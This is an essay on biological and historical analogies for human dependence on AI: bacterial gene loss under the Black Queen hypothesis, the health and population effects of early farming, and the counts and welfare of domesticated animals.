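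Researchers could check whether the assistants of parents and their grown children are more alike than those of unrelated people of similar age, income and country. If they were not, there would be no inheritance for selection to act on. For example, if couples with one kind of assistant had 2.2 children on average and other couples had 2.0, but the children chose assistants without regard to their parents' choices, the advantage would vanish in one generation. If relatives' assistants were more alike, researchers would still have to separate the AI's effect on family size from that of income, religion and everything else that parents pass on.

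Researchers could test whether a new firm built on a copied AI resembles its parent more than its rivals do, and whether the resemblance survives a complete change of staff. They would then need to find out whether firms that resemble successful parents produce more new firms. Results could come within years, because companies start and fail much faster than human generations pass.

Even a human-AI pair that passed such tests might not think as a single system. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, which reproduces and undergoes selection as a unit, from a cognitive individual, whose parts jointly maintain and revise what the whole knows. A complex cell became an evolutionary individual without having a mind, and a person and an assistant could become a single thinking system without reproducing as a pair.

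Shi describes five levels of integration, from an occasional tool to a shared system of thought. Today's AI commonly serves as a support that organises information while the person sets the goals and makes the judgements. More reciprocal routines are emerging, and a person's future work might come to depend on their shared history with a long-running agent. Heavy dependence is not enough for the highest level. For example, a driver may be lost without a navigation app, but the app is still an outside aid.

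To reach that level, a person and an AI would have to share memories of events and keep those memories from one session to the next. The person's recollections would change the AI's record, and the AI's retrieval would measurably change what the person later remembered or inferred. The shared memories would also have to affect other activities, such as planning and emotional judgement. Researchers could look for these effects now, but Shi considers the highest level unproven.

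Shi also requires that the person keep authorship and control. That is a sensible aim for designers, but it makes the test unsuitable for identifying the outcome Rainey fears. If an AI came to direct a person's memory and decisions, the two might work as one system and still fail Shi's test, because the person would no longer be in charge.

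## Evolution experiments on lost functions: the Black Queen hypothesis

*Buchnera* loses genes partly by chance, because few cells pass to each young aphid. Some open-ocean bacteria have also lost genes they seem to need, even though they live freely and in enormous numbers. In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) argued that natural selection favoured these losses because neighbouring cells already performed the lost functions. If a function uses up resources and its benefit leaks out, a cell that stops performing it saves those resources and still gets the benefit. Such cells spread until so few suppliers remain that losing the function is no longer an advantage. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades but one of them must take it.

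The suppliers don't have to be related to the cells they help or get anything back from them. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls them passive helpers, not cooperators. They resemble cattle that stir up insects that egrets eat, except that here the species that benefits loses the ability to provide for itself.

### An ocean bacterium without a defence

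The bacterium *Prochlorococcus* is the most numerous photosynthetic organism in the ocean. Sunlight acting on organic matter in seawater produces hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. Most of the bacterium's close relatives in the genus *Synechococcus* have an enzyme, catalase-peroxidase, that destroys peroxide. No *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by 2012 had the gene for it, though the common ancestor of the two groups probably did. When microbe-free seawater is left in the sun for a few hours, enough peroxide builds up to kill *Prochlorococcus* grown without other microbes.

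Morris, Johnson and colleagues showed in *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes* (2011) that *Prochlorococcus* survives in the sea because other microbes remove hydrogen peroxide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that removes it from its own interior also lowers the level outside.

Losing the enzyme benefits a cell if the saving outweighs the harm. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and the 2012 paper by Morris and colleagues estimates that a cell without it needs about 0.2% less iron. If growth rises in proportion, the descendants of one such cell could make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years. In the paper's simplest formula, the harm to a bacterium that cannot live unprotected equals the share of the necessary protection that is missing.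 A saving of 0.2% is therefore worthwhile only if neighbours provide more than 99.8% of that protection.

It is less clear whether the suppliers suffer. Many are bacteria that feed on carbon compounds and may get most of them from *Prochlorococcus*, in which case both sides gain. But *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that some competitors of *Prochlorococcus* also remove peroxide. Nobody can now find out whether they were doing so when *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene.

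### Why the loss stops, and what happens without suppliers

Suppose a bacterium can perform a protective function that slows its growth by 2%. If a fully protected cell that doesn't perform the function grows at a rate of 100, suppliers always grow at 98, because each protects itself first. Non-suppliers grow at 100 when at least a fifth of the community supplies the function, and at 90 when fewer do.

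If non-suppliers start as 1% of the community, their numbers relative to suppliers rise by about 2% per generation, and after roughly 300 generations they make up four-fifths. If suppliers then fall to 19%, the non-suppliers' growth rate drops to 90, and within one generation suppliers are back above a fifth. The mix stays close to one-fifth suppliers. In a real community, the harm would probably grow gradually as help declined, and the mix would settle where going without the function reduced growth by exactly 2%.

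The community grows slightly faster than before, at an average of 99.6 instead of 98. But it has become vulnerable to anything that removes the suppliers, such as a virus that infects only them or a population crash. If ten cells picked at random founded a new community, there would be an 11% chance that none was a supplier. Every cell would then grow at 90, slower than before any cell lost the function. A single supplier that arrived later would outgrow the others and restore the old mix. If no supplier arrived and no cell could regain the function, growth would stay at 90, and if the function were vital the community would die out. *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource* therefore compares members that keep every shared function to keystone species, on which a whole ecosystem depends.

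Such members may become rarer over time. A gene that uses 0.2% of a large cell's iron uses 0.4% of the iron in a cell that has already halved its needs, so cells that have lost some functions gain more by losing others. Morris and colleagues suggest that a community could end up with many stripped-down members and a few that perform several functions for everyone. This doesn't explain which species start losing genes. According to ASM's *Why Some Bacteria Evolve Reduced Genomes* (2025), many marine bacteria have not streamlined their genomes, and biologists don't yet know why.

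### Coexistence in the laboratory

*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* points out that the spread of non-suppliers does not guarantee that the two types will coexist. In *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014) tested whether they would, using a strain of *E. coli* that could not defend itself against peroxide. They gave it a plasmid carrying the gene for catalase-peroxidase. As the population grew, some cells lost the plasmid and became non-suppliers.

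Without peroxide, the cells that had lost the plasmid outcompeted the rest, so making the enzyme put cells at a disadvantage. With peroxide, both types survived for at least 1,200 generations in all three populations. Their proportions fluctuated as one type or the other gained helpful mutations, but the cells that didn't make the enzyme always depended on those that did.

In an account for the BEACON research centre, Morris reports that the suppliers evolved to make more of the enzyme than their ancestors had. The two types also diverged genetically, with two genes mutated in every supplier line and a different two in every non-supplier line.

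Both types competed for the same food, and in that situation the faster-growing type usually drives out the other. This made the experiment a demanding test of coexistence, and its result is good evidence that loss can stop before the last supplier disappears. But the experimenters had put the function on a piece of DNA that cells shed easily, so the experiment is weak evidence about how readily bacteria lose such functions in nature.

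### Bacteria that stopped making their own nutrients

Also in 2014, Glen D'Souza, Silvio Waschina and four colleagues measured the benefit to bacteria of losing the ability to make a nutrient they can take up instead. The study is a chapter of Waschina's dissertation, *Evolutionary systems biology of bacterial metabolic adaptation*. The researchers deleted single genes to make 20 mutants, 16 of *E. coli* and four of another bacterium, each unable to make one amino acid, vitamin or building block of DNA. Each mutant competed for 24 hours against the normal strain in a medium containing the nutrient it could no longer make.

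Seventeen of the 20 mutants outgrew the normal strain, typically by about 13%, when they had enough of the nutrient they could not make. Vitamin mutants needed far less of their nutrient than amino acid mutants did. The advantage probably came from not making the enzymes, since shorter DNA by itself saves few resources. For three of the pathways, the group calculated that making the proteins takes 34 times as many resources as making the DNA that encodes them.

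The group also examined 949 bacterial genomes and predicted that 76% of the bacteria could not make at least one of 25 essential nutrients. The figure was 85% among free-living bacteria, so living inside a host cannot be the only cause of these losses.

In those competitions, the experimenters supplied the nutrients. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, tested whether neighbouring cells could supply them instead. They put *E. coli* mutants that could not make one amino acid into tiny chambers, where about nine in ten cells were normal, and tracked individual cells under a microscope. With the amino acid added, the mutants doubled every 46 minutes and the normal cells every 50. Without it, the mutants took about three hours to double and the normal cells one hour. Mutants surrounded by other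 mutants grew even more slowly, because they were competing for the little amino acid that leaked from normal cells.

The mutants had an advantage but could not use it because their neighbours leaked too little, which is a serious limit on the hypothesis. Cells cannot easily stop peroxide from crossing their membranes, but many amino acids leave only through transport proteins, which could evolve to release less. *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites and resultant symbiosis* (2018) objects that the hypothesis leaves unclear why suppliers have not evolved to suppress such leaks, and proposes that leaking some chemicals benefits the leaking cell. Morris and colleagues had already accepted that suppliers probably need some benefit of their own where leakage can evolve.

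### Selection, disuse and chance

We can't tell why a gene disappeared from its absence alone. In the Black Queen hypothesis, cells without the gene outgrow cells that have it. Under relaxed selection, the gene no longer matters, so selection doesn't remove mutations that break it. In a small population, even a harmful loss can spread by chance, as happens in *Buchnera*. *Copy-number changes in evolution* notes that relaxed selection could also produce the same loss in many lineages, so finding that pattern isn't enough to identify the cause.

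Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gene loss in *Prochlorococcus* because its population is so large. Relaxed selection is harder to rule out, because broken copies of a useless gene can accumulate through repeated mutation over millions of years, and the 0.2% saving is a calculation, not a measured growth advantage.

Experiments can separate these causes by putting a deletion into an otherwise unchanged strain and measuring its growth. In *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012) found that about a quarter of the deletions they examined in *Salmonella* increased fitness in at least one growth condition. Some deletions that had spread during 1,000 generations in a rich medium also gave a substantial advantage when the group recreated them in the original strain. But in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs,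 Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) concluded that *E. coli* had lost the ability to use some nutrients mainly because mutations accumulated. Selection can evidently drive gene loss, but biologists have to show in each case that it did.

### Vitamin C and the primate diet

Most mammals, including lemurs, make their own vitamin C. Monkeys, apes and humans cannot, because an ancestor that lived about 60 million years ago lost the enzyme for the last step in making it. The ancestor's diet of plants supplied the vitamin, so individuals with a broken gene for the enzyme stayed healthy.

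The loss of vitamin C synthesis in primates resembles the losses described by the Black Queen hypothesis in that an outside supplier made the function dispensable. But plants make vitamin C for their own use and did not make less of it when primates stopped. The whole lineage could lose the gene, whereas bacteria that rely on one another for a function need some members to keep it.

There is also little evidence that the loss helped primates. Guinea pigs, many fish and some bats and birds have lost the same enzyme. Guy Drouin and two colleagues reviewed these cases in 2011, found that the losses were not related to diet, and concluded that they were probably neutral. Vitamin C is therefore a better example of relaxed selection. Depending on food for vitamin C became dangerous only when the supply failed, as it did for sailors who died of scurvy after months without fresh food.

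### Which losses can be undone

A second mutation can sometimes repair a gene broken by a small mutation, if the rest of the gene is intact. Drouin and his colleagues describe bats in which a broken vitamin C gene became active again. The human copy has lost whole sections, which no single mutation could restore.

Free-living bacteria, unlike *Buchnera*, can also regain lost functions by acquiring genes from other species. The gene for catalase-peroxidase has moved between species many times, and *Prochlorococcus* seems to acquire other genes as readily as most bacteria do. Morris and colleagues infer that it never regained this one because the gene would still bring no net benefit. If so, the dependence lasts because it is advantageous, and could end if the suppliers became scarce.

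Losses also become harder to reverse as they accumulate. Once a bacterium cannot complete one step in making a nutrient, the genes for the other steps are useless and tend to disappear. In the survey by D'Souza's group, for several nutrients that take many steps to make, three-quarters of the dependent strains had lost more than 85% of the genes. The method exaggerates this, since it counted a strain as dependent only when more than half of the steps were missing. But a bacterium that has lost most of a pathway would need to regain many genes before any of them was useful.

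### If AI is the supplier

Nobody appears to have applied the Black Queen hypothesis to AI in print, so applying it here is an inference. The nearest work, *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), models people losing skills they delegate to AI and compares this with *Buchnera*'s loss of genes. In the model, people relearn a skill at a rate that depends mostly on how much of it they still have, so a population with almost no skill left hardly recovers, even if the AI disappears.

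This irreversibility follows almost directly from Park and colleagues' assumption about relearning, although they say it emerges from the mathematics. Every child starts without the skill and learns it from teachers and books, which is more like a bacterium acquiring a gene from a neighbour than like *Buchnera*'s genome decay. The model includes a small allowance for education, and raising it cut recovery time from 78 to 28 units. A lost skill should be recoverable as long as some people still practise it or good records survive.

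An AI system would be an outside supplier, as plants were for primates. Its help would not become scarcer because people lost skills, so the loss would not stop at a fifth or at any other point unless the AI became expensive or unreliable.

The limit could return if AI depends on knowledge that people produce. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who add a little to everyone's general knowledge when they work to understand their own situation. This makes learning a leaky function in the Black Queen sense. According to the Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), general knowledge could gradually disappear in this model, which would make personalised AI advice useless too. The risk depends largely on how well public forums, professional networks and open repositories pool what individuals learn.

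Scarcity may not bring these suppliers back the way it does in bacteria. A bacterium that resumes making the enzyme protects itself immediately, but one person who resumes studying adds too little to general knowledge to benefit much from that addition.

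## The archaeological record: farming, population and health

People have depended on crops for about ten thousand years, and enough of their skeletons survive to give some idea of how that dependence affected them. Diamond (1987) argued in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* that farming let far more people live but made life worse for most of them.

One of his main examples is Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after the local people turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50% more defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of malnutrition in childhood. They also had four times as much porous skull bone, which anaemia can cause, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. The anthropologist George Armelagos, who studied the skeletons with colleagues, estimated that life expectancy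 at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

Armelagos and Mark Cohen edited *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), which collected similar evidence from many regions. Cohen thought most foragers took up farming only when they had to, and that they "traded quality for quantity" when they did. Diamond blames the farmers' diet, which was mostly one or a few starchy crops, and the risk of starvation if a crop failed. Farmers also lived close together, so infections spread more easily.

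Some people benefited from farming, because stored food allowed a ruling class to live off everyone else's work. In tombs at Mycenae in Greece, from about 1500 BC, royal skeletons were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and had an average of one decayed or missing tooth, compared with six for commoners.

### Did crops domesticate their farmers?

In *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), David Rindos argued that crops and farmers coevolved without anyone planning it. In *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari popularised the stronger claim that wheat domesticated people. Wheat was once a wild grass in the Middle East. It now covers much of the world's farmland because people clear fields for it, water it and protect it from pests.

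If domestication means evolution under another species' management, wheat did not domesticate people. Wheat doesn't manage anyone, and farmers changed mostly in their habits, not their genes. But the dependence does run both ways. Domesticated wheat holds on to its ripe seeds and needs people to sow them, and people became too numerous to live without crops. Both became far more abundant, so farming is a very successful mutualism by the biological definition, which counts only fitness and not whether farming was good for the farmers.

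### Height and ancestry

Adult height is a rough guide to childhood health, because hunger and disease slow growth. According to Diamond, men in Greece and Turkey averaged 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice ages but only 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC, after people there had taken up farming.

Ancient DNA suggests another explanation for such declines. Farming spread through Europe largely with migrants, who may have had genes for shorter stature. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

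*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compares the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their long bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA, to separate the effects of genes from those of health. The 46 people from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter relative to their predictions than the 23 earlier foragers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25.

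However, the genetic prediction explained only about 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also controlled for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (*P* = 0.12). They consider this an overcorrection, because ancestry and genes for height overlap. The study makes poor health among early farmers more likely, but it doesn't rule out ancestry as the explanation for the gap.

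The later recovery is even less certain. Relative to the genetic prediction, people were 1.95 cm taller in the Copper Age than in the Neolithic, 2.70 cm taller in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm taller in the Iron Age. But with ancestry controlled, Neolithic people were only 0.38 cm shorter than later people. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore be due to later migrants with genes for greater height.

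Signs of childhood stress were still common in Bronze Age skeletons, when height had largely recovered. Of the skeletons complete enough to check, 14 of 18 from the Neolithic and 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age had at least one of three such signs. People with these signs were not clearly shorter than people without them.

The decline in height also varied from place to place. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review, notes that most later studies confirmed the decline, but a few found none or even a small increase. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described a 6,000-year recovery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* traced body size, diet and population in the central Mediterranean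 over 30,000 years and found that the trends began millennia before farming and continued for millennia after it started. Farming may therefore have added to changes that were already under way.

### More births

The evidence for population growth is stronger. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel reported that the share of young people's skeletons in cemeteries rose abruptly as farming arrived. According to *A world full of children*, a blog post about the paper, this was the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 in 133 cemeteries in the northern hemisphere. Bocquet-Appel estimated that women were having about two more children each.

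When births increase, each generation is larger than the one before, so young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. A rise in the share of young skeletons can therefore be evidence of more births rather than more deaths. This rise appeared in places where people had taken up farming independently. Naji (2005) reported that the share of immature skeletons rose by 20 to 30% over 500 to 700 years in Europe and North Africa, and that 62 North American cemeteries showed a similar pattern over 600 to 800 years.

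One likely cause is that farmers stayed in one place. Diamond points out that a nomadic mother has to carry each child until it can keep up with the adults, so foragers spaced their children about four years apart. Farming women could have a child every two years.

### What skeletons can hide

In 1992, James Wood and three colleagues warned that unhealthy-looking skeletons could come from a healthier population, a problem they called the osteological paradox. Wright and Yoder explain in *Recent progress in bioarchaeology* (2003) that the problem arises because death is selective and people differ in frailty in ways that bones don't reveal.

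Lesions take time to form, so a child who dies within days of catching an infection leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives it for years may leave scarred ones. More lesions at Dickson Mounds could therefore mean that more people were ill, or that more of the ill survived. Height is similarly hard to interpret. If farming kept alive small, sickly children who would have died among foragers, the average adult would be shorter even though fewer children died.

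A rising birth rate can also make lives look shorter than they were. Suppose half of all people die at 5 and half at 45, so that life expectancy is 25. If the number of births grows by 1% a year, about 49% more people were born 5 years ago than 45 years ago, so about 49% more people now die at 5 than at 45. The average age at death is then about 21, although nobody's chances of survival have changed. With growth of 0.1% a year, it would still be 24.6. Growth would have to be very fast to explain all of a fall from 26 to 19, as at Dickson Mounds, but it could account for part of it.

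The paradox weakens any argument that rests on lesions alone, but it doesn't show that early farmers were healthy. Bioarchaeologists were still debating how to deal with the paradox when *Parsing the Paradox* (2019) appeared. Better evidence would come from living people, whose illnesses and births researchers can record directly.

### Foragers who settle today

The Agta of the northern Philippines live by fishing, hunting and gathering, but some have settled in permanent camps or taken up farm work. In *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016) used this difference to test Cohen's trade of quality for quantity. Blood tests on 345 Agta showed that viral and worm infections were more common in settled camps. More children also died there. Yet settled women had more births, and enough of their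 children survived to give them greater reproductive success overall.

*Hunter-gatherer health and development policy* (Page, Minter and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study, reports 63% higher child mortality for mothers in permanent camps than for those in temporary ones. Mothers in permanent camps can still leave more descendants if they have more children, as the following example shows. All its starting numbers are invented except the 63%. If a mobile mother has six children and 20% of them die, she loses 1.2 and raises 4.8. If a settled mother has eight and the death rate is 63% higher, she loses 2.6 and raises 5.4. Natural selection would favour settling in this case, even though the settled mother loses more than twice as many children.

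The follow-up also found that people in camps with water pumps had about five times the odds of a recent gut infection as people in camps beside mountain streams. People in camps near towns received more vaccinations and medical treatment, so a lack of medicine does not explain their worse health. But nobody assigned the Agta to camps at random, and sick families may have moved closer to a hospital. The Agta also face discrimination and competition for their land, which the first farmers may not have faced.

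Farm work also left the Agta less free time. For *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues visited ten camps and recorded four times a day what everyone was doing, making 10,706 observations. The share of work outside camp that was not foraging, most of it farming, ranged from zero to 80%. The trend across camps implies that adults in a camp at 80% had about 15 percentage points less daytime leisure than those in a camp that only foraged, or nearly two hours less in a twelve-hour day. The difference was about 22 points for women, while men showed no clear difference.

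Ten camps is a small sample, and the Agta are an imperfect model for prehistory. They mostly work in other people's rice fields, and rice farming there is much more productive than the first farming probably was. They also trade about half of their meat and fish, mainly for rice and other farm produce, and the rice they get for a fish has about 3.5 times as many calories as the fish. Some of the Agta foragers' leisure therefore depends on having farmers as neighbours.

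### Why anyone started

If farming meant more work and more disease, it is hard to see why people took it up. The usual economic explanation is that it produced more food per hour of work. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) tested this with records of recent foragers and of farmers who used only hand tools, accounting for processing time and for grain lost in storage or kept for seed.

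Cereals yielded 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work and wild foods 1,662, so farming was 63% as productive. Allowing for the risk of bad harvests and the wait between planting and eating lowered this to 58 or 59%. Bowles had few figures for wild foods, and they varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But most of the likely errors make early farming look more productive than it was. Recent farmers grow much better cereals than the first farmers did, and many have metal tools, while recent foragers live mainly on land that farmers didn't want.

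A family could still gain from a little farming. Suppose it averages 1,662 kilocalories an hour from foraging but gets only 800 in its least productive hours, when it digs for poor roots. It would get more food by spending those hours on a plot that yields 1,041. This explains why people started to plant but not why they gave up nearly all foraging, because the foraging they kept longest would have been the most productive. Bowles suggests that farming eventually took over because of its effects on population and warfare.

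### How extra food became extra people

Farming could produce more food in total even if it produced less per hour of work, because a planted field feeds many more people than the same area of wild land. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 foragers, farming doubles its food output, and the population then grows by 0.1% a year.

| Years after farming begins | People | Food per person, compared with before farming |
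|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1,105 | 1.81 |
| 350 | 1,419 | 1.41 |
| 700 | 2,013 | 0.99 |

The gain is gone after about 700 years. Nobody would have noticed the decline, because food per person falls by only about 2.5% every 25 years, much less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one.

It would also have been hard for any one family to prevent. If one couple in a village of 1,000 had one child fewer, everyone else would get about 0.1% more food, while the couple would lose a worker and someone to support them in old age.

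By itself, this mechanism only returns people to where they started. They end up worse off if farming also brings harder work, a poorer diet or more disease, and much of the evidence suggests that it did. In Guzman and Weisdorf's (2015) account, once fertility had returned to its original level, farmers were more numerous and more poorly nourished than their forager ancestors, and they worked longer hours.

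### Why farmers could not go back

After 700 years, the valley has about 2,000 people, but foraging could still feed only 1,000. If everyone went back to foraging, half would have to leave or starve. Leaving would be difficult if the neighbouring valleys had filled with farmers too.

Staying a forager was not safe either. If one group keeps its numbers constant while its neighbours grow by 0.1% a year, the neighbours outnumber it two to one after 700 years and, if they can find enough land, four to one after 1,400. Diamond thinks farmers drove off or killed many of the foragers who refused to take up farming. Bowles adds that grain stores and livestock are worth stealing, so farmers may have armed themselves more heavily and then used those arms to take land.

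Early farmers could still return to foraging for some time, however. Many societies grew some food for long periods without relying on it, and Bowles cites evidence that domesticating rice in China took as long as five thousand years. A group that still got most of its food from the wild could have stopped planting with little loss.

The strongest objection to calling farming a mistake is the gains that came later. Over the past two centuries, output has grown faster than population in most of the world, and people now live far longer than either the foragers or the farmers at Dickson Mounds. If output grows by 1% a year and population by 0.1%, output per person doubles in about 77 years instead of falling back. Modern cities and science could hardly exist without farming. But these gains took about ten thousand years to arrive, and the several hundred generations who lived in between did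 not benefit from them.

### What a comparison with AI would need

These studies of farming don't discuss AI. Bowles comes closest, since he names the computer among the technologies that economists expect to spread because they make work more productive. He argues that social effects may explain the spread of farming better than productivity does. AI would repeat the history of early farming only if each person gained by adopting it, everyone ended up worse off once most people had adopted it, and by then it was too late to stop.

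Suppose translators each produce 10 pages a day at $50 a page and earn $500. The first one to use AI produces 20 pages and earns $1,000. If all of them do the same and the price falls to $25, they earn $500 again, and anyone who gives up AI earns $250. The translators have then lost their gain and cannot return to their old method without being worse off, much as happened to the farmers.

But here competition removes the gain, not population growth, so this could take a few years instead of 700. The gain also isn't lost, because customers now pay half as much. The change would be a collective loss only if it did harm that outweighed the benefit of cheaper translations, for example if nobody learned languages well enough to catch the AI's mistakes. Similarly, in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse, each person gains from AI advice while the knowledge that everyone relies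 on shrinks.

Comparing people who use AI with people who currently don't could exaggerate the benefit of AI, just as removing the bacteria from Jeon's amoebae would exaggerate their benefit to the amoebae. For example, translators who use AI could earn twice as much as those who don't, even though no translator earns more than before AI arrived.

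## Counts and welfare studies of domesticated animals

Farming increased the number of domesticated animals as well as people. The evidence on how these animals fare is much more direct than the evidence on Neolithic farmers, because biologists can count living livestock and vets can examine them.

### How many there are

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the mass of every kingdom of life. They counted only carbon, so differences in water content would not distort the comparison. Kull (2019) quotes their figures for farm animals in *Statistics to open your eyes*. Livestock contained about 100 million tonnes of carbon, humans 60 million and wild mammals 7 million. Poultry contained 5 million tonnes, compared with 2 million for all wild birds.

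In a later, more detailed study, *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), a team led by Lior Greenspoon estimated live weight, which is roughly six times the weight of the carbon in an animal's body. Livestock weighed about 630 million tonnes, humans 390 million and wild marine mammals 40 million. Dogs weighed 21 million tonnes, about as much as all wild land mammals, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. The new total for wild mammals was higher than the 2018 figure, most likely because the data were better, since wildlife could hardly have recovered so much in five years.

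The latest estimate, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), puts wild mammals at about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts wild mammals now at 60 million tonnes and reports that the total weight of domesticated animals has grown about fivefold since 1850. The early figures for wild mammals rest on limited data. Estimates for prehistory are even less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises the common practice of citing one of them without its uncertainty.

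Total mass is also a poor guide to the number of individuals. All poultry together weigh a twentieth as much as other livestock, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts about 27 billion chickens alive at any time, compared with about 1.5 billion cattle. People slaughter more than 75 billion chickens a year. Estimates of the number of dogs range from 700 million to a billion, while there are perhaps a quarter of a million wolves.

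### The most numerous bird

Measured by evolutionary fitness, the chicken is the most successful bird on Earth. Most slaughtered chickens are broilers, which are raised for meat. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues measured how much breeding had changed them. They raised 180 chicks from each of three lines: one that the University of Alberta had kept without selection since 1957, another it had kept the same way since 1978, and a commercial line from 2005. All the chicks got the same modern feed, so any difference in growth came from their genes. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed per kilogram gained.

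Zuidhof's team measured growth, not suffering. The best-known survey of suffering in broilers is by Toby Knowles and colleagues, who reported in 2008 on how well 51,000 birds in 176 British flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. The true rates of lameness were higher, because farmers had already killed many of the worst cases. The main risk factors were linked to fast growth. Breeding companies have since selected for stronger legs too, so the figures may be lower today.

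Farmers usually slaughter broilers at five to seven weeks, although a chicken can live for more than five years. Few broilers would live that long if freed. Carys Bennett and colleagues (2018) cite a study in which keeping broilers to nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold. European Union rules allow up to 42 kilograms of bird per square metre. At 2.2 kilograms per bird, that is 19 birds, each with less floor space than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

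### Measuring how a life goes

Vets can measure injury, disease and stress hormones, and watch for behaviour typical of frightened or frustrated animals, but they can't tell from these how much an animal minds. A limp, for example, could come from pain or from a badly formed leg that doesn't hurt.

Researchers get better evidence of how animals feel by letting them choose. In 2000, Danbury and colleagues offered broiler chickens feed in two colours, one of which contained a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamest birds ate the largest share, which is good evidence that lameness hurts. Other experimenters make an animal push a weighted door to reach food, litter or company, and add weight until it gives up.

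An animal in a choice test can rank only the options in front of it, so a hen may prefer one cage to another without finding either acceptable. Researchers also have no agreed way to combine an animal's good and bad periods into a measure of its whole life, for instance by weighing five comfortable weeks against one painful one.

Breeding can also change what an animal wants. Selection for growth has given broilers such large appetites that those kept as parents would become too heavy to breed well if they ate freely. Farmers therefore often rear them on a third or less of what they would eat, which leaves them hungry. Selection could in principle also make animals want what people do to them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, recalls Douglas Adams's fictional cow, which longs for diners to eat it. The cow would pass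 any choice test, but most readers still feel that something has gone wrong, which suggests that they mean more by welfare than satisfied preferences.

### Dogs and working horses

Pet dogs do much better than broilers. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) found a median lifespan of 12.5 years among nearly 585,000 British dogs, but only 9.8 years for French bulldogs, whose flat faces make breathing difficult. Lifespans don't measure other problems, such as fear. Milla Salonen and colleagues (2020) surveyed the owners of 13,700 Finnish dogs and found that about a third of the dogs were afraid of noises such as fireworks.

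Most dogs roam freely, often living on scraps, rather than being kept as pets of this kind. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 pups from 95 litters on the streets of West Bengal for up to five years. Only about 19% lived long enough to breed, and people caused or contributed to 63% of the deaths. Such a population can still easily sustain its numbers despite these losses. An average litter of 3.8 pups leaves 0.7 survivors, so a mother who has three litters replaces herself and her mate.

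Horses, mules and donkeys still work in large numbers in poorer countries. Pritchard and colleagues (2005) examined 4,903 of them in Afghanistan, Egypt, India, Jordan and Pakistan. About 70% of the horses were thin, and more than three-quarters of all the animals had deformed limbs or an abnormal gait. The animals worked in and around cities and mostly belonged to poor people, so the figures don't represent horses kept in other conditions, such as police horses or Mongolian herds.

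| Animal | What people want from it | Evidence on its life | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Company | Median lifespan of 12.5 years in Britain | Another pet, perhaps a machine |
| Free-roaming dog | Often nothing | About 19% of pups in West Bengal lived to breed | Nothing to replace, though cleaner streets would leave less food |
| Broiler chicken | Cheap meat | Slaughter at about six weeks, with 27.6% walking poorly in the British survey | Meat substitutes, if they became cheaper |
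| Working horse | Pulling and carrying | About 70% thin in the five-country survey | Engines |

These studies used different methods, so the table cannot precisely rank the four animals by welfare. But the most numerous of the four has the shortest life, and there is little sign that more numerous species have better welfare.

### Did animals gain by joining people?

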